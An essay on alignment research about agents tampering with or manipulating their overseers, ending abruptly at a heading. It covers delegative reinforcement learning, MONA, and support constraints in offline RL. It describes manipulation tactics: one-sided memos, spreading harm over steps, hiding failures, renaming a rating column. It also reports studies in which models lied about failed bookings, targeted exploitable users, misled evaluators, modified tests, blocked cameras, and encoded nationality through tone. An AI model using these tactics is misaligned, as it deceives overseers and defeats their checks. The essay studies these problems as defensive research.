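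The words "every uncorrupt state" make this very demanding. The overseer would almost never produce the whole report with ten slanted choices. But once nine of the choices are in place, the overseer has a one-in-twenty chance of making the tenth, which leads to a deceived overseer. The first condition therefore fails in that state, and this overseer is not locally sane. To be locally sane, overseers must avoid tampering even in situations that they would hardly ever reach themselves but that an agent might steer towards.

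### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory's shared folder contains two undocumented scripts, red and blue. One checks the week's analyses for errors, which brings a reward of 0.9. The other overwrites the rating form so that every later rating reads 10. The research assistant can also file the standard report without running either script, for a reward of 0.5.

The assistant has two hypotheses and gives each a probability of one half. Under the red hypothesis, the red script is the useful one, and the overseer files the standard report in 90% of weeks and runs the red script in the other 10%. The blue hypothesis is the same with the colours swapped. The red hypothesis is true, but an ordinary reward learner would try both scripts and then keep running the blue one, because it gets the highest ratings.

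In the first week, the assistant draws the red hypothesis and prefers to run the red script. It delegates instead, because the overseer would never run that script under the blue hypothesis. If it had drawn the blue hypothesis, it would also have delegated, because the overseer would never run the blue script under the red one. The overseer files the standard report, which was equally likely under both hypotheses, so the assistant learns nothing and delegates again the following week.

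Eventually the overseer runs the red script. This was impossible under the blue hypothesis, so the assistant's probability for that hypothesis drops to zero. The assistant then runs the red script every week and never delegates again. It has also learned that the blue script is the corrupting one, although nobody ever ran it.

The assistant delegates ten times on average. Over 500 weeks, its expected total reward is about 446, compared with 450 for running the red script from the start and 270 for the overseer working alone.

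The agent can also stop delegating without finding anything useful. Suppose a third hypothesis is that both scripts overwrite the form and the overseer always files the standard report. The three hypotheses start out equally likely, and η is 5%. Each week that the assistant delegates and the overseer files the standard report, the third hypothesis becomes a little more likely. After 28 weeks, the other two have both fallen below 5%, so the assistant deletes them and files the standard report from then on. If the red hypothesis was true, the chance of 28 standard reports in a row was about 5%. In that case, the assistant has lost a useful tool but done no damage.

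The outcome is worse if the overseer is less careful than the theorem requires. Say the overseer runs the blue script by mistake once in a thousand weeks. In about 1% of cases, this happens before the overseer first runs the red script. That single mistake overwrites the rating form and also convinces the assistant that the blue script is safe and useful, because under both other hypotheses the overseer would never run it.

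### How much the agent loses while learning

Kosoy's 2019 theorem bounds the agent's regret, averaged over the hypotheses, by a constant times the sum of four terms:

η*N* + *t*/*T* + √((1 − γ)*T* ln *N*/η) + ((1 − γ)*T* ln *N*/η²) × (1/ε + |*A*|).

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, and *t* measures how large the loss from a recoverable mistake can be. The first term covers the risk of deleting the true hypothesis. The second covers long-term losses at the boundaries between intervals, the third covers losses from acting on wrong hypotheses, and the fourth covers losses from delegating.

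Deleting hypotheses sooner makes the first term larger and the last two smaller. The best compromise is to let η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^¼ and let *T* grow in proportion to (1 − γ)^−¼. All four terms then shrink at the same rate, and for γ close enough to 1,

regret ≤ *C* × [*N*⁶ ln *N* × (1/ε + |*A*|) × (*t* + 1)]^¼ × (1 − γ)^¼,

where *C* is a constant. This holds whichever hypothesis is true. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on its average loss per round halves, while the number of delegations at most roughly doubles. The 2017 result for corrupt states has the same dependence on γ.

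The agent delegates only a small number of times because it learns from each delegation. It delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the overseer might do, so the overseer's choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. The agent starts with ln *N* nats of uncertainty, and each delegation removes, on average, an amount at least proportional to ηε. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most proportional to ln *N*/(ηε).

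The bound becomes very weak when there are many hypotheses. Because of the factor *N*⁶, if their number doubles, the agent must look more than 64 times as far ahead to get the same guarantee. Plaut and colleagues also point out that updating the probabilities is intractable without strong assumptions, such as a finite list of hypotheses. Their own result covers infinitely many states, as in the real world, where an agent never sees exactly the same state twice. It doesn't require the overseer to avoid every catastrophe, but it guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the overseer. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its overseer, but only on the stronger assumption that the overseer avoids every catastrophe.

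In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen suspected that the theorem applied only to environments where every state can be reached from every other, which would exclude traps. This objection seems mistaken, because the proof discards only states that the agent can never reach from its starting point and keeps those that it can enter but never leave.

### Objections and replies

Kosoy wrote in the 2017 post that these conditions are "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". They assume an overseer who can already avoid any catastrophe, while Kosoy's eventual aim was an AI that could prevent catastrophes that people cannot.

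One reader asked why anyone should expect such an overseer to exist, since avoiding every catastrophe would require understanding much of what the agent was doing. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem. A person might act sensibly when working alone, but not when taking over halfway through an agent's plan without knowing the reasons behind it. Kosoy suggested that the overseer keep a written record of their reasoning, which the agent would then have to continue. This might make handovers safer, but it does little about lapses unrelated to the agent, such as an overseer gradually ceasing to read the reports before scoring them.

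The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different doubt. Traps model an agent that causes a disaster by mistake, and he was more worried about one that does so on purpose. Kosoy replied that most deliberate tampering can also be seen as ignorance. An agent that hacks its reward channel is acting on a wrong model of which states are corrupt, and the overseer's choices correct that model. This reply is convincing inside the formalism, where the agent gives corrupt states a reward of zero and so has no incentive to enter them. It applies less well to a trained system that seeks high ratings whether or not they are accurate.

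Shah also wondered how much the approach achieved if the agent stays safe only by avoiding anywhere reward hacking might occur. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which somebody has scrambled the overseer's brain to produce high rewards, and Shah agreed that it should not.

In the same discussion, Kosoy acknowledged that real corruption comes in degrees and that a real overseer avoids most but not all of it. A better theory would require the agent to stay close to the overseer's policy, using a measure similar to the ratio cap, so that corruption would accumulate only slowly. Such a theory would not need a sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupt states, but it would still need an overseer who very rarely causes corruption.

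Shah then asked whether the method offered anything beyond having a person review all the agent's actions, apart from saving effort. Kosoy said the current version was more or less that, with a rather conservative reviewer. Shah gave the example of an agent that is rewarded for making paperclips and builds a complicated gadget, which the overseer doesn't recognise as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy answered that the overseer would not build something they didn't understand, so the agent could not build it either. As with the four-thousand-line script, this is a real advantage over approval, but it depends on overseers not running things they don't understand, and people run unfamiliar software all the time.

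The most serious objection may be that the theorem assumes one of the agent's *N* hypotheses is exactly true about both the environment and the overseer. Kosoy argued that this adds no difficulty, because any very capable agent already needs detailed models of the world and the people in it. Shah disagreed, arguing that many more hypotheses probably produce capable behaviour than produce behaviour that is both capable and safe. The example of the two scripts supports Shah's worry. An assistant could predict the overseer well in nearly every week and still be ruined by wrongly assuming that the overseer never runs the harmful script.

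### Weaker assumptions and later work

Kosoy relaxed the conditions almost immediately. In a version from November 2017, some uncorrupt states are dangerous, meaning that a catastrophe is impending. In these states the overseer may lose long-term value, or cause corruption, with a small probability δ per step. Once the danger has passed, the original conditions apply again. MIRI notes that under the relaxed conditions the agent can prevent catastrophes that the overseer could not prevent alone.

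Kosoy's illustration resembles a combination lock with *n* binary digits. The overseer types digits at random but is much more likely to confirm the right combination than a wrong one. Every step carries a small chance of catastrophe, and finding the combination by luck takes about 2ⁿ steps, so for large *n* the overseer alone almost certainly fails. The agent has a short list of candidate combinations. It can enter each one itself, because the overseer might press any digit, and leave the confirmation to the overseer. The agent's chance of catastrophe falls towards zero as *n* grows. The overseer therefore doesn't need to be able to find a good plan, but must recognise one and be nearly incapable of accepting a bad one.

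A later scheme doesn't require the overseer's actions to be free of corruption. Instead, the overseer regularly reports how likely the task is to succeed, and corruption counts as failure. The agent quantilizes over short periods, with the overseer's own behaviour as the base policy. If the overseer reports a 1% chance of failure and the report is accurate, the chance of corruption under the overseer's own policy is at most 1%, and the quantilizer can raise it by a factor of at most 1/*q*. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that the scheme still relies on people behaving well, because their estimates have to be well calibrated. Good calibration is a weaker requirement than never tampering, and researchers could test it by comparing people's estimates with what happens.

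Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) still lists traps as an open problem. Finding the best plan when traps are possible is computationally intractable in general, even with a small number of simple hypotheses. One approach in the overview replaces the overseer with a set of actions known to be safe, which the agent uses to discover others. The overview also treats as unsolved the case where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the general theory of regret bounds to a setting designed for such cases. This is relevant to Shah's objection about hypotheses but not to the overseer's reliability.

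The overview's main proposal for alignment no longer limits the agent to the overseer's actions. Under "superimitation", an AI works out a person's goals from their behaviour and pursues those goals by whatever methods work best. It uses only behaviour from before it could influence the person, so it gains nothing by changing them. In a more recent funding proposal for a small research group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists navigating traps as a goal, but hopes to achieve it through agents that reason about their own computations.

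## How an agent could manipulate its overseer using only plausible actions

Kosoy's theorem assumes premise 2, which is doubtful for reports and arguments. How a writer decides what to include in a report affects what a reader can safely conclude from it, so a sentence that is harmless from an honest colleague may mislead when an agent picks it for its effect on the rating.

An agent that takes only plausible actions can still manipulate its overseer in at least four ways. It can tell the overseer only the true things that support one side, combine harmless steps into a harmful plan, repeat a rare human lapse more often than a person would, or take an ordinary action whose effects the overseer doesn't know.

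### Selection, composition, frequency and ignorance

Suppose the overseer spends two hours every Thursday comparing the week's results with the raw data, and asks the research assistant whether the check is still worth the time. The assistant writes a memo with five true reasons to drop it, but leaves out that the check caught a serious error two years ago and that the laboratory has since added data sources that nobody else inspects. The assistant is manipulating the overseer by selecting which facts to include. A busy overseer might have written the same memo, but would probably have thought of the missing facts while writing it. An overseer who only reads the memo may not think of them and may drop the check, leaving the assistant's later work unchecked.

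In composition, the agent spreads the harm over several steps. The assistant might move old raw data to an archive to save space, shorten the report template, and start sending the report late on Friday afternoon. The overseer has done each of these things before, and there is a good reason for each. But checking a number now takes an hour instead of a minute, and the report arrives just before the weekend, so the overseer gradually stops checking. In the report with ten slanted choices, individually plausible choices also add up to harm, but within a single document.

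Frequency matters because readers rely on a writer's usual habits. The overseer leaves a failed analysis out of the report 2% of the time. Suppose that an analysis fails in half of all weeks. If a report written by the overseer mentions no failure, the chance that there was one is

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 2%,

so a reader can take silence as good news. If the assistant leaves out every failure, the chance is 50%, and silence tells the reader nothing. Yet no single report contains anything that the overseer would never write. A ratio cap with *q* = 0.1 would let the assistant leave out at most 20% of failures, which brings the chance down to about 17%. A cap with *q* = 0.01 would not limit the omissions at all.

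The overseer's ignorance is a problem even if the agent acts only once. Suppose the script that processes the ratings enters a 10 whenever it can't find the rating column. The overseer doesn't know this, and because they sometimes rename columns to tidy spreadsheets, they might one day rename that one by accident. The assistant, which has read the script, can rename it on purpose in the first week. Strictly speaking, this overseer doesn't meet the conditions of Kosoy's theorem, because one of their plausible actions leads to a corrupt state, but people can't know to avoid an action when they don't know its effects.

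A stricter formula would help with some of this. A ratio cap on whole plans makes a long chain of convenient steps very unlikely, and a tight cap on omissions means the overseer can still learn something from the agent's silence. Neither cap does much about a misleading memo that the overseer would quite often have written, or a harmful action that looks like routine tidying. All these formulas measure how usual an action is for the overseer, which is only loosely related to its effect on oversight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) makes a similar criticism of KL penalties, pointing out that the distance from a starting policy is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard the policy is to supervise.

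### Reasoning the overseer could have written

Shah's self-replicating robot is another case of ignorance. Kosoy answers that the agent can't build what the overseer wouldn't understand. On its own, that limit would make the agent much less useful, because many good plans look strange until somebody explains them.

The diary-like written record that Kosoy wanted overseers to keep is also meant to solve this problem. The overseer acts on a complicated plan only after writing down the reasoning behind it. An agent limited to the overseer's plausible actions must then do the same, with an explanation that the overseer would understand and find convincing. If the research assistant wanted to replace the laboratory's analysis software, for example, it would first have to explain in the notebook what was wrong with the old software and how the new software worked.

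The restriction applies to the explanation as well as the plan. Kosoy thought this gave partial protection against manipulation, because the agent can only use explanations the overseer could have produced. It can't write strangely hypnotic text that no person would come up with, or carry out a long series of commands without stating a purpose.

But Kosoy added that the defence is not enough by itself. The agent can write down every argument the overseer could have thought of for a position, and none against it. The memo about the Thursday check does this. Someone writing the diary honestly would usually record some doubts, so a very one-sided entry might be improbable enough for a strict limit to exclude. However, people also write one-sided entries when they have made up their minds, and an agent could imitate the overseer on those days.

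In that exchange, Kosoy suggested fixing this by building on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, but only as a research direction. A second system that gains by finding what the first one left out would have a reason to bring up the error from two years ago. This addresses selection directly, and it could also help with ignorance if the second system has read the rating script.

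Debate still depends on the judge, because both sides can choose arguments for their persuasive effect, and an overseer with little time may reward the better presentation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists debate among several ways of using language models to help human evaluators, but notes that most studies of such methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here.

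### When well-meant help changes what the overseer wants

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that an AI could corrupt its overseer without trying to. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for errors. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances and may give almost random answers outside it.

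An AI that sincerely tries to help could take people outside that range. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them something far more addictive than video games. If they ask for help with a philosophical question, it might find an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. More generally, Dai argued that searching for whatever people like most is, in effect, searching for adversarial examples to their values.

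One researcher replied that the comparison was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions are wrong. Dai agreed that this often protects people from each other, but gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples of it failing. A system that searches much harder than any cult leader would presumably succeed more often. Dai also thought that an AI would learn manipulation more easily than protection against it, because it is simple to measure whether a person has accepted a belief but hard to define the difference between manipulating and informing them.

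Kosoy agreed that human judgment might fail critically in situations people cannot comprehend, and called this a special case of the corrupt states in delegative reinforcement learning. This classification is fair because an overseer persuaded by a bad argument gives unreliable guidance.

The reply is less reassuring about how the agent would learn to avoid such states, because the agent has to learn from an overseer who never does anything that leads to them. People do ask for the most convincing case for a view, try addictive products and accept sudden power. For the research assistant, a request as ordinary as "find me the best argument for our theory" might be dangerous. If the overseer would plausibly make that request and read the answer, the restriction lets the agent provide it.

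### Language models that learned to manipulate

Two studies from 2024, both using models that are small by current standards, showed that training on human feedback can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot further, using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

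The users wanted support with a harmful habit, advice about a risky choice, help with a booking, or a view on a political question. Within a few rounds, the chatbot began to behave badly in all four settings. When users asked for advice, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful option, an example of selection. The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error message. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

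Next, Williams and colleagues made only some users exploitable. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, it learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. It didn't need an obvious clue, such as a note that the user was gullible. When exploitable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, the chatbot learned the pattern even faster.

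A model's average distance from its starting policy can hide a large change that affects few users. If the model departs by 50 nats in conversations with 2% of users and doesn't change with the rest, the average is only 1 nat. A restriction therefore has to hold in each situation separately, as the formal definitions require. Standard tests also missed much of the change. The manipulative chatbots often did no worse than the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

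The attempted remedies are especially relevant to premise 2. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That model had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The filtering stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A travel agent might ask that innocently, so filtering out the obvious lie pushed the chatbot towards a plausible action that served the same purpose.

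The study has several limitations. The users were simulated, and real booking tools don't fail every time. The filter removed conversations from the training data, whereas a support constraint would stop the agent from taking forbidden actions. Training on conversations of up to ten steps produced no significant further harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The study is therefore better evidence for manipulation in one or two replies than for manipulation built up over many steps.

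Wen and colleagues tested whether models could mislead real people. They started with two models trained to imitate examples, which made them more like a base policy than an ordinary chatbot is. One imitated answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate, and the other imitated correct solutions to programming problems. The researchers then trained both with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model or another stand-in for human judgment scores the outputs.

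The question-answering experiments used two reward models, one trained on judgments about this kind of task and the other on general user preferences. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests. For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the outputs came from the model before or after RLHF.

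| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved outputs more often after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't affect them. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less.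 The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the problem. More careful human judgments may not be enough to fix it, because the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

Some of the misleading methods were ones that people also use. The question-answering models quoted passages that happened to support the wrong answer and built more consistent arguments around them. The programming model wrote longer, more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The models also invented evidence, which an honest overseer would not do, so a good restriction might have prevented that.

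Neither study directly tests the restriction, because neither limited the model to actions an overseer might plausibly take. The training method that Williams and colleagues used has a setting for how strongly it ties a model to a reference version. They set it to 0.1, but we can't tell from that how far the model moved. Wen and colleagues' main comparisons concern approval and correctness, not distance from the starting model. It would be useful to know whether misleading outputs increase even under a small KL budget, since that would be the more serious problem for premise 2.

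Later work has looked more at coding agents. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises findings that these agents exploit or modify unit tests when this earns reward, and that models in training can learn to exploit the systems that check their answers. Reward hacking learned in a company's real coding environments can also lead to broader misbehaviour. These results make tampering a practical concern, but they provide less evidence about premise 2, because an overseer would rarely rewrite a test to make a broken program pass. The restriction could therefore rule out much of this conduct if it worked as intended.

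### Removing the incentive for multi-step plans

Composition has a more direct remedy, which changes how the agent learns instead of which actions it may take. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind with Shah as senior author, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An ordinary reinforcement learner also counts the rewards it expects later, but a MONA agent picks the action that maximises

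immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is worth taking.

Suppose the research assistant might archive the raw data to make its later reports harder to check. Under ordinary training, the higher ratings in later weeks would reinforce this step. Under MONA, the step receives credit only for its immediate reward and any approval the overseer gives for tidying the folder. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to control the current approval.

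The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

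The second environment contains a good example of selection. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from that summary alone. In the artificial data, an applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

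The ordinary agent scored above this limit even though its summaries almost never mentioned nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the Welsh applicant's summary described the finances favourably, while the English applicant's stressed how little money was left after expenses. A human loan officer could have written either summary, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality flagged neither. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

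The third environment is a four-by-four grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for a double reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Farquhar and colleagues also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit. This shows that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than working only because the agent never discovers the trick.

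The protection depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, a separate, unchanging copy of the model made the decision, and the resulting score served as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that this copy would take nationality into account. The same could happen if the research assistant's overseer approved changes by trying them for a month and looking at the ratings. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for the overseer to ask whether an action would help if the overseer personally finished the task. They expect that developers will often have to ask, more loosely, whether it would help if the agent carried on.

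The camera results relied on perfect approval, computed from the intended behaviour, which Heath replaced with learned estimates. None of the agents showed reward hacking, but the best one that used a learned overseer did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either, so these results are weak evidence that MONA stays safe with imperfect approval.

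MONA only partly blocks the other three routes. A one-sided memo or a report that leaves out this week's failure can win approval at once. Renaming the rating column also works at once if the script turns that week's rating into a 10. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve reward hacking within a single step, including sycophancy. Most of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found took only one or two replies, so MONA would have prevented little of it. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step manipulation, because the agent could have picked up the tendency elsewhere or could stumble on a suitable first step.

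MONA's protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as one step. If the whole Friday report is a single step, the assistant can still coordinate ten slanted choices to win approval for it. If each choice is a separate step, MONA removes the reward for coordinating them, but the overseer has to judge every choice before seeing the finished report. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, they say, this could be a severe constraint, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

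## What offline reinforcement learning shows about staying within the data

Researchers have tested restrictions on an agent's actions most thoroughly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. There, the agent has to stay close to the record because it may badly misjudge actions that are missing from it, not because it might tamper with oversight. But the formulas are largely the same as those proposed against tampering, and researchers have compared them on shared tasks for years. Most of this evidence concerns premises 3 and 4, that the agent can tell which actions are plausible and that those actions are useful enough. A smaller part deals with incorrect rewards, which is closer to tampering.

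### How maximising picks out errors

Most offline methods learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. It estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes *a* now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. For each recorded step, the new estimate is

reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next state).

The record contains the reward and the next state. But the action with the highest estimate may be one that nobody took in that state, in which case the estimate is only a guess based on similar cases.

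Suppose the research assistant learns from a record of the overseer's past weeks. Each situation allows ten actions, and the record contains three of them. Every action brings a reward of 0.5 a week and γ is 0.9, so the true value of every action is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The assistant estimates the three recorded actions correctly, but its guess for each of the other seven is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The guesses are right on average, but the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − (½)⁷, or more than 99%, so the highest estimate is almost always 7.

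The error then spreads to the recorded actions, whose estimated value rises to 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8 in the next round of learning. If the guesses for the untried actions are again off by 2 in either direction, the best of them is now 8.8, which raises the estimate for the recorded actions to 8.42. Over further rounds, the highest estimate approaches 25, five times the true value. If the assistant considers only the three recorded actions, every estimate stays at 5.

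An agent that could act would soon discover the mistake by trying the overrated action and receiving 0.5. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the problem extrapolation error and showed how much harm it does when the agent can't act. They trained two agents on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using the same algorithm and data. One agent controlled the robot and produced the data, while the other only learned from that data. The second agent did much worse in every trial. It also failed when it learned from a million steps recorded from an expert, because it overestimated the values of other actions and soon preferred them.

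A larger record may not solve this. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* reports an experiment with expert data for a simulated running robot in which returns were negative while value estimates were enormous. Adding more data did not eliminate the gap between them.

In both offline reinforcement learning and tampering, a search for high reward leads to actions that are worse than they appear, and a more thorough search does more damage. But the offline learner overestimates the reward it will receive, while an agent that edits its rating form correctly predicts a high reward.

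### Three ways to stay close to the record

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). With a finite number of states and actions, the agent picks

the action *a* with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among those for which the pair (*s*, *a*) occurs in the record.

If each action always has the same result, an agent limited to the actions recorded in each state provably does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded state. But a robot's actions are continuous forces, so the exact same action hardly ever recurs. BCQ therefore trains a generative model on the record to propose likely actions, uses a second network to adjust them slightly, and picks the one with the highest value.

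The next method, BEAR, established the support constraint in this field. The constraint permits only actions whose probability under the recorded behaviour, β(*a*), is at least a threshold ε. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* derives an upper bound on the agent's loss with two parts. One grows as the permitted policies move further from the recorded states, and the other grows as the restriction rules out better policies. Lowering ε increases the first part and reduces the second, which expresses the tension between premises 3 and 4 mathematically.

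Nobody knows β exactly, so BEAR approximates the constraint with samples. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to compare a few of the agent's actions with a few recorded ones, and keeps the average below 0.05. With so few samples, the statistic depends mostly on whether the two sets cover the same range and less on how common each action is.

BEAR learned well from data produced by random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. BCQ did well on data from near-optimal policies but badly on data from random ones, because it mostly imitated the actions in the data. When the researchers replaced BEAR's constraint with a limit on KL divergence, results on data from partly trained policies got worse.

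Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the choice of actions free and lowers the value of unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the training objective that pushes values down for actions the agent favours and up for actions in the record. After one round of learning,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = usual estimate − α × [π(*a*)/β(*a*) − 1],

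where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent takes an action 90% of the time that the record contains 10% of the time. The ratio is 9, so the value falls by 4. If the agent takes the only other action 10% of the time, against 90% in the record, the value of that action rises by about 0.44.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, then with high probability the agent does not overestimate its own performance. An earlier form of the penalty, without the −1, tends to underestimate values too much, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field.

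The quantity in square brackets, averaged over the agent's choices, is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between π and β. It is zero only if the agent takes every action exactly as often as it appears in the record, so CQL works as a distribution constraint. This is a disadvantage if the common actions in the record are bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots, and CQL did worse as the share of random data increased.

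### Records that vary more in some situations than in others

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them dangerous. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* that most real datasets are uneven in this way, and that distribution constraints handle them badly because they apply equally strongly everywhere. A constraint strict enough to make the agent stop at red lights also makes it copy the average driver when merging, while a looser one may let it run the light.

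The first test was a maze of narrow halls and wide rooms on a 24 × 16 grid. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it received a reward of 1 only on reaching the goal. In the halls, the recorded behaviour always moved towards the goal. In the rooms, it mixed random moves with a strong bias in the wrong direction. A good agent therefore had to follow the record closely in the halls and depart from it in the rooms.

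CQL and advantage-weighted regression, which both use a distribution constraint, failed to reach the goal at every constraint strength the researchers tried. When the constraint was strong, the agents copied the aimless behaviour in the rooms, and when it was weak, they hit the walls in the halls. Singh and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. The more the agent's required departure from the recorded behaviour varies between situations, the less a distribution constraint can safely improve on that behaviour, even with the best possible setting.

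Their remedy changes which values CQL pushes down. Ordinary CQL raises the values of recorded actions according to how common they are, so a common bad action benefits. The new method, which they call ReDS, trains an additional policy ρ to find such actions:

ρ(*a*) is proportional to β(*a*) × exp(−*A*(*a*)/τ).

Here *A*(*a*) is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in that state, and the temperature τ sets how sharply ρ concentrates on the worst actions. ReDS lowers the values of actions drawn from an equal mixture of π and ρ. This cancels the benefit to common bad actions, so the agent can concentrate on a good action even if it is rare in the record. Actions missing from the record still get a heavy penalty. ReDS reached the goal of the maze 80% of the time.

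Singh and colleagues then built uneven records for a harder task, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. In the "noisy" records, the robot acted more randomly in some parts of the maze than in others. In the "biased" records, it favoured certain routes.

| Record | BEAR | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 0 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 0 | 73 | 74 |
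| Large maze, noisy | 0 | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 0 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS had its clearest advantage on the noisy records, which were the most uneven. BEAR scored zero throughout, so a support constraint is not enough if the method only approximates it crudely. On a task where a robot arm sorts objects into bins, ReDS raised the success rate from 6.1% to 23.1% with a very uneven record, but made almost no difference with a more even one (31.2% against 31.4%).

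The standard benchmark, D4RL, gives less reason to prefer support constraints, since earlier studies found that distribution constraints did as well or better on it. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the policies that generated the D4RL data, whose actions were about equally varied in every state. On their measure of unevenness, the standard maze datasets scored 2, while their new noisy and biased datasets scored 18 and 9. On six D4RL datasets of walking, running and hopping robots, their support-constraint method, ReDS, scored 550.3 in total, and CQL, which uses a distribution constraint, scored 523.5. They describe the two methods' performance as similar.

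The laboratory's record is probably uneven in the same way. The overseer almost never touches the rating form, but writes reports in many different ways. A distribution constraint tight enough to protect the form would also force the assistant to reproduce the overseer's average report. A support constraint can protect the form and still let the assistant always write the best kind of report in the record. This is good evidence for premise 4. But ReDS does better because it makes rare recorded actions common, and an assistant that leaves out every failed analysis also makes a rare recorded action common. A benchmark that measures only reward can't distinguish the two.

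### Support constraints in 2025 and 2026

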